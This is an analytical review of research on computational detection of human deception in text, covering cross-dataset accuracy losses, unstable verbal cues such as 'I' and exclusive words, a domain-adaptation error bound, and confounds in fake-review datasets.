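When researchers moved classifiers from one game to another, or from paid-for reviews to Yelp reviews, they changed the authors, the lies and the labelling method at once. The mildest test changes only the topic, and even that can lower a classifier's accuracy on opinion essays by 15 percentage points. On a different dataset, many classifiers do no better than guessing, but in a meta-analysis of thousands of models, the average loss on new datasets was less than five points. Both findings can be right because the average covers very different pairs of datasets.

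### The same kind of essay on a new topic

*The Lie Detector* (Mihalcea and Strapparava, 2009) introduced three sets of honest and false texts. *Estimating the Amenability of New Domains for Deception Detection* (Fitzpatrick and Bachenko, 2016) reports that the topics were abortion, the death penalty and a best friend, with 300 honest and 300 false texts in all. When Mihalcea and Strapparava trained and tested on the same topic, their best accuracy was 77 percent, on the best-friend texts. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, their best accuracy was 62 percent, on abortion.

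These two scores are for different topics, but they are enough to set a minimum for the loss. No cross-topic score was above 62 percent, so the change of topic lowered accuracy on the best-friend texts by at least 15 points. If each topic had 200 texts, the margin of error on 62 percent is about 7 points, so the classifier probably still did better than guessing.

Fitzpatrick and Bachenko also describe a 2003 study by Newman and colleagues with five datasets. One had spoken accounts of a friend, one had denials of a mock crime, and three had opinions on abortion, one spoken, one handwritten and one typed. Accuracy on datasets left out of training ranged from 48 percent on the mock crime to 67 percent on the handwritten abortion opinions. The classifier tested on the handwritten opinions was trained on data that included the other two abortion datasets, while the one tested on the mock crime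 had no training data about a crime.

Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2014) used the same three topics with writers from the United States, India and Mexico. They collected 100 honest and 100 false essays per topic from each of the two English-speaking groups. In *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains*, Panda and Levitan (2023) report that classifiers trained and tested on a single topic or a single country scored between 63 and 73 percent. They count the 2014 study among the growing evidence that classifiers do poorly outside the domain they were trained on.

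For the DecOp dataset, Capuozzo and colleagues (2020) collected honest and false opinions on abortion, cannabis, euthanasia, gay marriage and migration policy, in English and Italian. They trained classifiers on four topics and tested them on the fifth. Panda and Levitan cite this as one of several studies in which training on combined domains gave better results.

The design of opinion datasets like these can make classifiers fail on a new topic. Each participant writes an honest opinion and then argues the opposite. Suppose that 80 percent of the participants want to legalise cannabis. Then 80 percent of the texts against legalisation are lies, compared with 20 percent of the texts in favour. A classifier could be right 80 percent of the time just by recognising which side a text is on, but that would be useless for detecting lies about euthanasia.

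### Five datasets and twenty transfers

Panda and Levitan trained classifiers on each of five datasets and tested them on all five:

- the 1,600 positive and negative hotel reviews
- 980 news articles, half from mainstream websites and half written by paid workers who imitated the style of news reports
- 7,168 single sentences on any topic, from paid workers who each supplied seven truths and seven lies
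- 400 of the American essays on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend
- 12,791 short statements, mostly by politicians, that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated

A fifth of each dataset was held back for testing. Each cell in the table gives two accuracies in percent, first for a logistic regression on TF-IDF-weighted single words and then for a fine-tuned BERT.

| Trained on | Hotel reviews | News | Sentences | Essays | Politicians |
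|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 88.7 / 90.9 | 51.5 / 52.0 | 50.3 / 50.0 | 45.0 / 55.0 | 36.0 / 45.3 |
| News | 51.6 / 57.2 | 63.3 / 78.6 | 49.0 / 51.8 | 52.5 / 50.0 | 54.7 / 62.0 |
| Sentences | 55.0 / 47.8 | 48.5 / 47.4 | 60.5 / 64.2 | 37.5 / 40.0 | 55.1 / 58.1 |
| Essays | 48.7 / 45.6 | 56.1 / 56.6 | 50.8 / 50.4 | 56.2 / 61.3 | 61.5 / 50.1 |
| Politicians | 51.6 / 50.6 | 51.0 / 50.0 | 49.8 / 50.4 | 48.7 / 50.0 | 65.3 / 67.4 |
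| Best constant guess | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.8 |

The logistic regression trained on hotel reviews labelled 88.7 percent of the held-out hotel reviews correctly. Its accuracy on the other four datasets ranged from 36.0 to 51.5 percent. Panda and Levitan conclude that it is a useful model of fake hotel reviews but clearly not a robust model of deception.

The hotel classifier's 36.0 percent accuracy on politicians' statements mostly reflects the mix of labels, though it looks like the worst failure in the table. Of the 2,559 statements in that test set, 902 count as truthful and 1,657 as deceptive, so guessing "truthful" every time would get 35.2 percent right, about what the classifier got. Calling a random 97 percent of the statements truthful would also score about 36 percent. The classifier may have done roughly that, since politicians seldom mention the topics it associates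 with deception, such as husbands, luxury and Chicago hotels.

In the same column, the essay classifier scored 61.5 percent on politicians' statements and the BERT trained on news scored 62.0 percent, both worse than the 64.8 percent from always answering "deceptive." Even the logistic regression trained on politicians' statements beat that baseline by only half a point.

Two of the five datasets don't really label deception. PolitiFact rates whether a statement is accurate, and a politician can be sincerely wrong. (Panda and Levitan also counted "half-true" statements as deceptive.) The news dataset labels whether a story is real, which is a borderline case because the workers who invented the fake articles knew they were false. Transfers to or from these datasets could fail because the labels mean different things. But excluding them doesn't improve the results. The six transfers among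 the hotel reviews, sentences and essays average 47.9 percent with logistic regression and 48.1 percent with BERT.

The essay results are also very noisy. The test set has 80 essays, so each one is worth 1.25 percentage points, and guessing would score between 39 and 61 percent in about 95 of 100 such tests. Guessing would get 40 essays right on average. The hotel classifier got 36 right (45.0 percent) and the logistic regression trained on essays got 45, so neither is clearly different from guessing. The lowest score in that column, 37.5 percent, falls just outside the range, but one such score among twenty transfers isn't surprising.

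Averaged over the five datasets, logistic regression scored 66.8 percent on the dataset it was trained on and 50.2 percent on the others. The fine-tuned BERT averaged 72.5 and 51.0 percent. The more powerful model thus learned more about each dataset, but hardly any of what it learned was useful on the others. When Panda and Levitan left BERT's own weights fixed and trained only the layers added on top, it averaged 49.3 percent on other datasets.

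After fine-tuning on the essays, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, got only 35.9 percent of the 320 hotel reviews right. That is too far below chance to be luck, since guessing would rarely score below 44 percent. The model had learned something from the essays that carried over to the hotel reviews with the opposite meaning. Some cues do reverse this way. For example, Velutharambath and Klinger found that the word "I" is associated with honesty in the essays and with lying in the hotel reviews.

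The size of the loss depends on the baseline. The logistic regression trained on hotel reviews was 88.7 percent accurate on hotel reviews but 51.5 percent accurate on news, a loss of 37 points. But news articles are harder to classify, and a logistic regression trained on news got only 63.3 percent, which is 12 points better than the one trained on hotel reviews. The 37-point loss is relevant to someone who has read about a 90 percent accurate lie detector and wants to use it on news, and the 12-point loss to someone deciding whether to pay for labelled news articles.

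A small loss of accuracy doesn't always mean that a classifier transfers well. The hotel classifier lost an average of 43 points on another dataset. The essay classifier lost only 2, but it was hardly better than guessing on its original dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose.

### Fourteen datasets

For UNIDECOR, Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on each of their fourteen datasets and tested it on all of them, including 182 tests on a dataset the model wasn't trained on. They report F1 on the deceptive label. Most models did better on their own dataset than on the others. The exceptions were the trial transcripts, the single sentences and a set of interviews about people the speaker liked or disliked, where a model trained on another dataset did slightly better. Velutharambath and Klinger call these differences negligible. For the single sentences, the likely reason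 is that the model trained on them is weak, since Panda and Levitan's best classifier got only 64 percent of those sentences right.

Models transferred better between similar datasets. In Velutharambath and Klinger's leading example, a model trained on the Chicago hotel reviews had an F1 of 0.76 on the Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus, a set of 1,492 reviews of hotels and electronic appliances. A model trained on the Boulder corpus had an F1 of 0.66 on the Chicago reviews. The two datasets use very similar vocabulary, with a similarity score of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

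The model trained on the Boulder reviews scored 0.66 on the hotel reviews. Giving every review the same label scores 0.67, so by this measure the model was no better than guessing.

The F1 of 0.76 is harder to judge because Velutharambath and Klinger contradict themselves about the Boulder labels. Their table of datasets lists 1,041 truthful and 451 deceptive reviews, but their description of the corpus gives 451 truthful reviews and counts the rest as fake or deceptive. Labeling every review deceptive would score 0.46 if the table is right, which would make the transfer a clear success, but 0.82 if the description is right, which is better than the transfer did.

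The description is more plausible than the table. Salvetti and colleagues, who built the corpus in 2016, asked for three kinds of review: honest ones, false reviews of something the writer knew, and invented reviews of something the writer didn't know. Velutharambath and Klinger merged the last two into one deceptive class. In a balanced design, that class would contain about two thirds of the reviews, which fits the figure of 1,041. If the table were right and only 451 reviews were lies, an F1 of 0.76 would require an accuracy of at least 81 percent. That would be surprisingly high for a model trained only on reviews of Chicago hotels and tested on reviews that included products such as toasters.

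If most of the Boulder reviews are deceptive, labelling a random 83 percent of all the reviews as deceptive would be enough for an F1 of 0.76. The hotel model may have done something similar. Its fake training reviews came from Mechanical Turk and its truthful ones from review sites, whereas all of the Boulder reviews, honest or not, came from Mechanical Turk. A model that had learned to recognise Mechanical Turk writing would label most of them deceptive. The 0.76 is therefore not good evidence of transfer without a count of the labels in the original corpus.

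Velutharambath and Klinger found similarly good transfer between two sets of Amazon book reviews and between the two sets of opinion essays, but neither pair is a demanding test. The two sets of book reviews share 62 reviews, about a quarter of the smaller set, so unless someone removed the duplicates, the models were partly tested on texts they had been trained on. Both essay collections include abortion as a topic, and for both, people were asked to argue against their own opinion.

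Some of the other scores reflect the share of lies in a dataset more than transfer. When tested on the dataset it was trained on, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.77 for the Mafiascum documents and 0.95 for the Diplomacy messages, with an F1 of 0 for both. A model that never answers "deceptive" would get the same scores, because 76.9 percent of the Mafiascum documents and 94.9 percent of the Diplomacy messages are truthful.

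A model can easily learn to call every message truthful when 95 percent of them are, because this already keeps the average error low and a faint signal of lying isn't enough to lower it further. Velutharambath and Klinger also blame the length of the Mafiascum documents. RoBERTa can process only about 500 word pieces at a time, so it presumably used only the beginning of each document.

A model that labels every statement "truthful" on its own dataset will probably do the same on other datasets, so its F1 of 0 there is no evidence about whether cues transfer. Class imbalance can also raise scores. Scores are exceptionally high when the test set is Box of Lies, where 80 percent of the statements are deceptive, and Velutharambath and Klinger attribute this to the number of lies. They suggest correcting such imbalances by oversampling, which means repeating examples of the rarer class in the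 training data.

### An average loss of 4.7 points

The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues gives a much milder picture. From 289 reports they catalogued 6,136 models, and they pooled the 3,653 whose accuracy and methods were reported well enough. Pooled accuracy was 74.4 percent on a balanced dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 71.2 to 77.4 percent. (Unbalanced datasets are a problem here too. Where 90 percent of the texts have the same label, the predicted accuracy is 83.6 percent, which is worse than always giving that label.)

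Loconte and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the data source, label quality, the way the text was turned into numbers, model type, the share of the larger class and the testing method. It predicts 81.1 percent accuracy for cross-validation and 76.4 percent for tests on a different dataset, a loss of 4.7 points. Both predictions are averages over the mix of methods and datasets in the literature, so they aren't directly comparable with the 74.4 percent. The 76.4 percent estimate is based on 821 models from 30 reports.

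The regression doesn't subtract a fixed number of points. It works on the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, and a test on a different dataset lowers this by 0.38. That multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.38), or about 0.68. The same change costs different models different amounts:

| Accuracy at home | Odds of a correct answer | Odds on a different dataset | Predicted accuracy there | Loss |
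|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0% | 1.50 | 1.03 | 50.6% | 9.4 points |
| 74.4% | 2.91 | 1.99 | 66.5% | 7.9 points |
| 88.7% | 7.85 | 5.37 | 84.3% | 4.4 points |

For a model with the pooled accuracy of 74.4 percent, the regression implies a loss of about 8 points, not 4.7. The last row shows the accuracy of Panda and Levitan's hotel classifier on its own dataset. The regression predicts 84 percent for it on a new dataset, but it scored between 36 and 52 percent.

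### Why the average is so much smaller than the worst losses

Loconte and colleagues acknowledge the large losses, citing studies in which a classifier that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions. The average loss is small partly because of which tests it includes.

The meta-analysis counts any independent dataset as a "different dataset", however similar it is to the training data, so some of these tests are easy. In the study by Li and colleagues, a classifier trained on hotel reviews lost only three points of accuracy on restaurant reviews, but about 20 on doctor reviews. Since fake reviews are by far the most common subject in the field, many of the 821 models may have been trained on one set of reviews and tested on another.

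Fitzpatrick and Bachenko found no loss of accuracy between an account of fraud and an account of theft. Their classifier used features such as hedges, negative expressions and claims not to remember. Trained on the fraud account, it scored 76.8 percent on the theft account, compared with 75.2 percent when trained on the theft account itself. Trained on the theft account, it scored 70.5 percent on the fraud account, compared with 68.2 percent when trained on the fraud account itself. But each account came from a single speaker, and the theft account was only 1,315 words long. They also don't report what share of the claims were lies, so giving the same answer for every claim might have done as well.

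Another test used an interview with a man who was later convicted of murdering his wife. Only one of the 32 claims that could be checked was false, so always answering "true" would have been 96.9 percent accurate. The home classifier got 81.3 percent, and the classifier trained on reviews got 21.9 percent. The man had deceived his interviewer mainly by leaving things out, which a classifier of individual claims can hardly detect.

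The regression has a single coefficient for all tests on different datasets, whether the classifier moves from hotels to restaurants or from hotels to politicians. This average can hide a few very large losses. For example, if nine in ten tests lost 1 point and the tenth lost 38, the average loss would be 4.7 points. Loconte and colleagues don't break down the results by how similar the datasets are, so readers can't tell from the meta-analysis whether the actual losses are this uneven.

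The regression's adjustments could also make the loss look smaller. It estimates the effect of a new dataset with the data source and label quality held constant, but in practice these often change together. Someone who trains a classifier on paid-for fakes and uses it on a review site gets new texts and worse labels at the same time. If accuracy falls, the regression may attribute part of the fall to the labels. This helps separate the causes, but it leaves out some of the loss that a user would experience.

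Within each report, the regression gives most of the weight to the largest test sets. It allows for differences between reports and between datasets, but treats the remaining differences between models as sampling error. The sampling variance of a model's log-odds is about 1 / (n·p·(1 − p)), where n is the number of test texts and p is the accuracy. At the same accuracy, the variance for a test on 100,000 reviews is therefore a thousandth of the variance for a test on 100 essays. Treating the remaining differences as sampling error also makes the confidence interval around the coefficient, from −0.40 to −0.36, implausibly narrow for an effect that varies so much between pairs of datasets.

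The difference is more likely to come mainly from how the pairs of datasets were chosen than from Loconte and colleagues' decision to exclude research on fake news. Without the news articles and the politicians' statements, Panda and Levitan's transfers still average 48 percent. Panda and Levitan tested every combination of five widely used public datasets that differ greatly in topic and form, so almost all of their transfers are between texts with little in common. In the 30 reports in the meta-analysis, researchers tested the pairs they had a reason to test, and researchers often have a reason to start with two similar datasets.

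A better estimate would require recording whether each transfer changed the topic, the form of the text, the population or the type of lie. Panda and Levitan measured the distance between datasets and found that accuracy tended to be lower for more distant pairs. But they had only twenty pairs, and accuracy was close to chance on nearly all of them. Until researchers measure more transfers of intermediate difficulty, the best guide for a new use is a test on the most similar pair of datasets available, compared with always guessing the same label.

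## Do any verbal cues to lying hold across settings?

Lying doesn't change people's wording in the same way everywhere, which makes it harder for classifiers to transfer to new settings. Across dozens of studies, a few cues differ between truths and lies on average, but the differences are small. The best-known cue, the word "I", is a sign of honesty in some datasets and of lying in others.

### Why liars might choose different words

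Someone who says "I" takes responsibility for a statement, and liars may prefer to distance themselves from what they say. If so, lies should contain fewer first-person pronouns and more words about other people. Liars may also use more negative words if they feel guilty or afraid.

Lying also takes mental effort because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with what the listener knows, and watch whether the listener believes it. Lies should therefore be shorter and simpler, with fewer exclusive words such as "but", "except" and "without", which separate what belongs in a story from what doesn't. And if memories of real events contain more sensory and spatial detail than imagined ones, according to reality monitoring theory, lies should mention fewer sights, sounds and places.

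The theories don't always predict the same verbal cues. Hauch (2015) reports in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* that many researchers who apply reality monitoring expect lies to contain more words about thinking, because reasoning is typical of imagined events. Hauch predicted fewer, because people who remember a real event often explain how they remember it.

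### False opinions and a stolen dollar

In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues looked for general cues to lying in the five studies that Fitzpatrick and Bachenko describe, which included 568 texts by 287 students. In three of the studies, students gave their real opinion on abortion and also argued the opposite. In a fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes with the feelings reversed. In the fifth, a mock crime, half of the 60 students took a dollar from a book, and all 60 then denied taking it when questioned by an interrogator.

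The researchers used 29 LIWC categories and left out words about subjects such as religion and death, so that the results wouldn't depend on the topic. Five categories predicted lying in more than one analysis. The table gives the difference between truths and lies for each category, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the words were more common in truths.

| Cue | Abortion, video | Abortion, typed | Abortion, handwritten | Friends | Mock crime |
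|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| "He", "she", "they" | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Exclusive words | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.42 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Motion verbs | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.29 |

Only exclusive words differ between lies and truths in the same direction in all five studies, and in the descriptions of friends the difference is almost zero. The students who had taken the dollar used "I" more than the innocent ones.

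Newman and colleagues report 67 percent accuracy on the abortion texts and 61 percent overall. UT Austin's *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* gives a figure of 67 percent next to Pennebaker's general advice that people who tell the truth use "I" more. But Newman and colleagues measured both accuracies on the same five studies they had used to fit the formula. When they fitted a formula to four studies at a time and tested it on the fifth, accuracy averaged 61 percent on the three abortion studies and 51 percent on the other two, weighted by the number of texts in each study.

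Even the formula fitted to all the texts seems to have been useless outside the abortion texts. It classified 266 of the 400 abortion texts correctly, and about 346 (61 percent) of all 568 texts. If the same cut-off produced both figures, it classified about 80 of the other 168 texts correctly, or 48 percent.

The abortion result may not be about lying either, because a classifier can use the same shortcut on these texts as on other opinion datasets. About three quarters of the students were pro-choice, so calling every pro-life text a lie and every pro-choice text honest would have been right 74 percent of the time, more often than the formula was. Leaving out words about religion doesn't remove this shortcut if one side qualifies its position more and so uses "but" and "except" more often. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that further research has to separate the signs of lying in general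 from the signs of lying about abortion.

They also point out that the five formulas gave very similar scores, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1. But any two of the formulas shared three of their four training studies, so they would have largely agreed anyway.

### Forty-four studies together

*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of verbal cues to lying that were counted by computer. The full version, in Hauch's dissertation, covers 44 studies, 79 cues and 1,093 comparisons of truths with lies.

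The average difference between lies and truths was almost zero, at −0.01 standard deviations. Ignoring direction, the average was 0.26, but this overstates the effect of lying because random noise also produces differences. In a study of about 100 texts, typical for this meta-analysis, a cue unrelated to lying would still show a difference of about 0.16 on average, ignoring direction.

Some predictions about mental effort held. Truths contained more exclusive words (a difference of 0.24). Lies were also shorter (0.24) and had a less varied vocabulary (0.48, but from only seven studies). Liars used more negations (−0.15) and more angry words (−0.27).

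Sensory and spatial detail was a poor cue to lying. Words for hearing were somewhat rarer in lies (0.17), but words for seeing, time and space showed no reliable difference. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were slightly rarer in lies (0.13), although Hauch had predicted they would be more common.

The evidence for distancing depends on which words the program counts. After Hauch excluded a study of children's reports that found a difference in the opposite direction (−1.63), first-person pronouns as a whole were slightly more common in truths (0.14). Singular forms such as "I" showed no reliable difference (−0.06).

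To see how much a difference of 0.24 would help a lie detector, suppose that a cue's values follow a bell curve for truths and another of the same width for lies, with their centres d standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the centres, and on a balanced dataset

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For exclusive words, that gives Φ(0.12), or about 55 percent, roughly what people achieve without counting anything.

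Combining weak cues can improve accuracy. If k independent cues each have an effect size of d, their combined effect size is d√k, so five cues as strong as exclusive words would give 61 percent accuracy. Reaching 90 percent would take more than a hundred such cues. Real cues overlap a lot, so combining them helps less than this formula implies.

### When the event or the listener changes

Hauch also compared studies by the emotional tone of the event and the amount of interaction. The next table shows the results for four cues. Positive numbers again mean that a cue was higher in truths.

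| Cue | Neutral event | Negative event | No interaction | Person-to-person conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" and other singular forms | −0.25 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.34 |
| Exclusive words | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Number of words | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Negative emotion words | −0.22 | −0.65 | 0.05 | −0.79 |

The value for "I" changes sign in both comparisons, so differences in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average, which is near zero. Hauch suggests that people who lie about wrongdoing may say "we" to share the blame. Writers of fake hotel reviews, who have no conversation partner and no wrongdoing to deny, used "I" more than real guests did, which fits the negative values in the table.

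The type of event matters too. The difference for all first-person pronouns combined was 0.31 when people stated attitudes and −0.11 when they described their own experiences. It's hard to tell a story about yourself, even a false one, without saying "I". Negative emotion words were a sign of lying about experiences (−0.57) but not about attitudes (0.06).

These comparisons are less certain than the averages. The value for "I" in person-to-person conversation comes from only three studies, and the groups of studies differ in other ways too. Hauch tested many combinations of cue and setting and reported only the significant ones, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

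Still, lying can have the opposite effect on a cue from the one theory predicts. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 text conversations, found that liars wrote more words overall and more words about seeing and touching, though theory predicted fewer of both. As predicted, they used fewer words referring to themselves.

Newman and colleagues instead attribute such disagreements to differences in how studies measure self-references. An earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues had found no overall link between lying and self-references, with differences ranging from −0.91 to 0.86 in individual studies. Newman and colleagues objected that some of those studies counted the word "I" while others counted how often the speaker was the subject of a sentence. That could account for part of the spread. But their own five studies all used the same word count, and their results for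 "I" still ranged from −0.24 to 0.85.

### A weight with the wrong sign

Velutharambath and Klinger calculated how strongly LIWC categories correlate with the labels in each of UNIDECOR's fourteen datasets. The correlation between "I" and truth is +0.39 in the older of the two sets of Amazon book reviews but −0.33 in the Chicago hotel reviews, where "I" is associated with deception. (Their text assigns the +0.39 to the newer Amazon set, but their table gives −0.16 for that one.) The labels in the older Amazon set come from indirect clues, so the +0.39 may partly reflect how Fornaciari and Poesio chose the reviews.

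The correlation between text length and truthfulness also changes sign. Longer texts tend to be truthful in the essays on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend (+0.22), but deceptive in a radio game where panellists try to pass off invented stories as true (−0.21). In the hotel reviews the correlation is only +0.02, as expected, because Ott and colleagues matched the lengths.

The two correlations for "I" correspond to differences of about 0.85 and −0.70 standard deviations. Imagine a classifier that uses "I" and exclusive words, and suppose that exclusive words have Hauch's difference of 0.24 in both datasets. If the two cues are independent and follow bell curves, fitting a logistic regression to the Amazon reviews gives approximately

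z = −0.85 × (rate of "I") − 0.24 × (rate of exclusive words)

with both rates in standard deviations from the dataset's average. Take a fake hotel review that is one standard deviation above average on "I" and one below on exclusive words. Its z is −0.85 + 0.24 = −0.61, and the probability of deception is 0.35. The classifier labels it truthful because of the very word that should have given it away.

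This classifier would be right about 67 percent of the time on the Amazon reviews and 38 percent of the time on the hotel reviews. A classifier that used only exclusive words would be right 55 percent of the time on both. A classifier fitted to a single dataset therefore relies on the stronger cue, even if that cue reverses elsewhere, and the weaker cue adds nothing. Real classifiers have many more inputs. In a new setting, some of these reverse and others stop mattering, so accuracy is usually near 50 percent instead of far below it.

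### Cues in different cultures

A cue can also reverse between cultural groups doing the same task in the same language. *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 study by Taylor and colleagues of 320 people in North West England. Each participant wrote one true and one false statement in English. When lying, White British and White European participants used fewer first-person and more third-person pronouns, while Black African and South Asian participants did the opposite.

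Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the difference between individualist cultures, in which people are mainly responsible for themselves and their close family, and collectivist ones, in which ties to the wider group are stronger. Liars from individualist cultures distance themselves from the lie, while those from collectivist cultures distance their group from it. Negations were a sign of lying only in the collectivist groups. All the groups used more positive words and fewer negative ones when lying, which contradicts Hauch's average for negative emotion.

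Papantoniou and colleagues looked for such patterns in eleven datasets from the United States, Belgium, India, Russia, Mexico and Romania, using country as a stand-in for culture. They found signs that some cues, mainly pronouns and the expression of sentiment, have cultural origins, and concluded that a detector needs information about both the culture and the domain. Their datasets are weaker evidence about culture than Taylor's experiment, because they also differ in language and in type of text, which includes reviews, opinions and radio transcripts.

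Word counts can also fail when the language changes. Spanish speakers often leave out the pronoun because "soy" already means "I am". A program that counts only the word for "I" would therefore miss most of their references to themselves. Only four of the 44 studies in Hauch's meta-analysis used languages other than English.

People also have trouble detecting lies across cultures. In three studies that Papantoniou and colleagues list, judges were right 54 to 59 percent of the time about people from their own culture and 49 to 51 percent about people from another.

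### Weak cues or no general cues?

Hauch and colleagues think some predicted cues are real but weak and depend on context. Velutharambath and Klinger found no cue that was consistent across domains and datasets, and they suggest that deception may depend too much on the liar's goal and the stakes for such a cue to exist.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Velutharambath and Klinger list only cues whose correlation reached 0.15 in at least three datasets. The difference of 0.24 for exclusive words corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, so a cue of that strength could be present in all fourteen datasets and still be missing from the list. Their analysis is good evidence against strong general cues but provides little evidence about weak ones.

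Exclusive words are the best candidate for a weak general cue. After Hauch removed two outliers, the results of the remaining 18 studies varied little more than sampling error would explain. For "I", by contrast, about 92 percent of the variation between studies was not due to sampling error.

But a consistent difference between lies and truths isn't necessarily caused by lying. Many participants lied by claiming opinions they didn't hold. If people know fewer qualifications to a position they reject, they will write "but" less often when arguing for it, even if they openly say they are playing devil's advocate. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger built essay datasets that separate false belief from deception, and found the usual cues practically absent.

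The theories also do little to stop researchers from explaining results after the fact. Researchers have attributed a low rate of "I" in lies to distancing and a high rate to an effort to sound believable. Both accounts are plausible, but a classifier's designer has to know in advance which one will apply to the new texts.

Simple word counts may be part of the problem. Hauch argues that they capture vivid detail badly because recognising it requires context, and some researchers have since built features from specific details instead. A designer who keeps only the stable cues from the meta-analysis can avoid the worst reversals, but a classifier based on exclusive words would be right only 55 percent of the time, which is little better than chance.

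## What do classifiers learn instead of deception?

Cues that reverse, such as "I", are only one reason classifiers fail on new datasets. Some classifiers have only learned to recognise where the texts came from. Others have learned a word that is a real cue to lying, but are then used on texts in which liars and truth-tellers both use that word more. Accuracy can drop to chance in any of these cases.

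### One word, three failures

A hypothetical classifier measures only how often "very" occurs per hundred words. In its training data, truthful texts average two and lies average four, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The best cut-off is three, which gives an accuracy of 84 percent. The table shows what can happen on a new dataset.

| Cause of failure | Average in new truths | Average in new lies | Accuracy with the old rule | Best accuracy "very" could give |
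|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 84% | 84% |
| Confound in collection | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Change in the texts | 5 | 7 | 51% | 84% |
| Change in how lying affects wording | 4 | 2 | 16% | 84% |

In the confounded case, the training lies came from a crowdsourcing site whose workers write "very" four times per hundred words even when they are honest. The training truths came from a review site where people write it twice per hundred words. The new truths and lies all come from the review site, so the frequency of "very" no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

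Lying does add two uses of "very" in the new texts, but they come from a site where everyone gushes, so the old cut-off labels nearly every text deceptive. Raising the cut-off to six would restore the original accuracy.

Lying can also affect wording differently in the new texts. Suppose they are court testimony, and liars try to sound sober, so they use "very" less than honest witnesses do. No cut-off helps unless researchers also reverse the rule, and they need labelled lies from court to know that they should. If lying in court has no effect on "very", the result looks just like a confound.

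All three problems can occur together when a classifier is applied to a new dataset. The accuracy of Fornaciari and colleagues' classifier fell to chance on real Amazon reviews, probably mainly because of a confound. Liars use "I" more than truth-tellers in some datasets and less in others, which suggests that the way lying affects wording also changes.

### A limit on the error

A theorem from machine learning separates these problems. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved that for any classifier h in a given family of classifiers,

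target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + D + λ

D measures the distance between the two domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source texts and some fraction of target texts, and D is the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. It doesn't depend on the labels, so researchers can estimate it from unlabelled texts. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the family can achieve.

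The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about a target text, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

target error(h) ≤ target error(h*) + target disagreement(h, h*)

The target disagreement exceeds the source disagreement by at most D. Whenever h and h* disagree about a source text, one of them is wrong, so the source disagreement is at most source error(h) + source error(h*). Together, these give the bound.

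In the courtroom example, the source error is 0.16. D is zero because the two sets of texts look identical without their labels. But λ is 1, since any rule based on "very" that classifies 84 percent of the reviews correctly gets 84 percent of the testimony wrong. The bound is therefore 1.16, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. With the confound, every rule has a target error of 0.5, so λ is 0.66. The theorem doesn't distinguish a confound from a real difference between lie types, because both are counted in λ.

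A change in the texts mainly raises D. If a classifier could recognise the gushing site from other words, it could use a cut-off of three on one site and six on the other, which would lower λ to 0.32.

If two lie types share no cue, λ matters most. More training data can lower the source error, and researchers can sometimes make the domains look more alike. Neither helps with λ, which they can't even estimate without labelled lies from the target. A rule that works on one lie type is then guessing on the other, and guessing alone contributes an error of 0.5. A classifier could escape this by recognising which type of lie it faces and switching rules, but that requires the texts to look different, which raises D. (The theorem only sets an upper limit, so a large λ doesn't prove that a particular transfer will fail.)

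### Fake reviews with and without the confounds

To measure the effect of confounds, researchers have to collect the same kind of lie in more than one way. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson did this with smartphone reviews in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021). They varied whether the writer owned the product and where the review came from, both of which usually differ between genuine and fake reviews.

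The researchers recruited 1,169 people on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site for academic research. Phone owners named the phones they had liked most and least, and reviewed them either honestly or with the opposite of their true rating. Other participants wrote one positive and one negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online but couldn't paste text into the form. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews from verified purchases and matched them to the participants' reviews by phone and star rating as far as possible. The final dataset had 4,168 reviews, half of them from Amazon.

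The classifier averaged many randomised decision trees and used LIWC categories, parts of speech and n-grams as features. The researchers removed 94 percent of the single words and nearly all the word pairs so that phrases such as "verified purchase" would not identify Amazon reviews. They used ten-fold cross-validation on balanced classes.

| Comparison | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
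| Honest owners and lying owners, both from Prolific | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Honest owners and lying non-owners, both from Prolific | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Honest Amazon customers and lying owners from Prolific | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Honest Amazon customers and lying non-owners from Prolific | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Honest Amazon customers and honest owners from Prolific | 88.3% | 85.2% |

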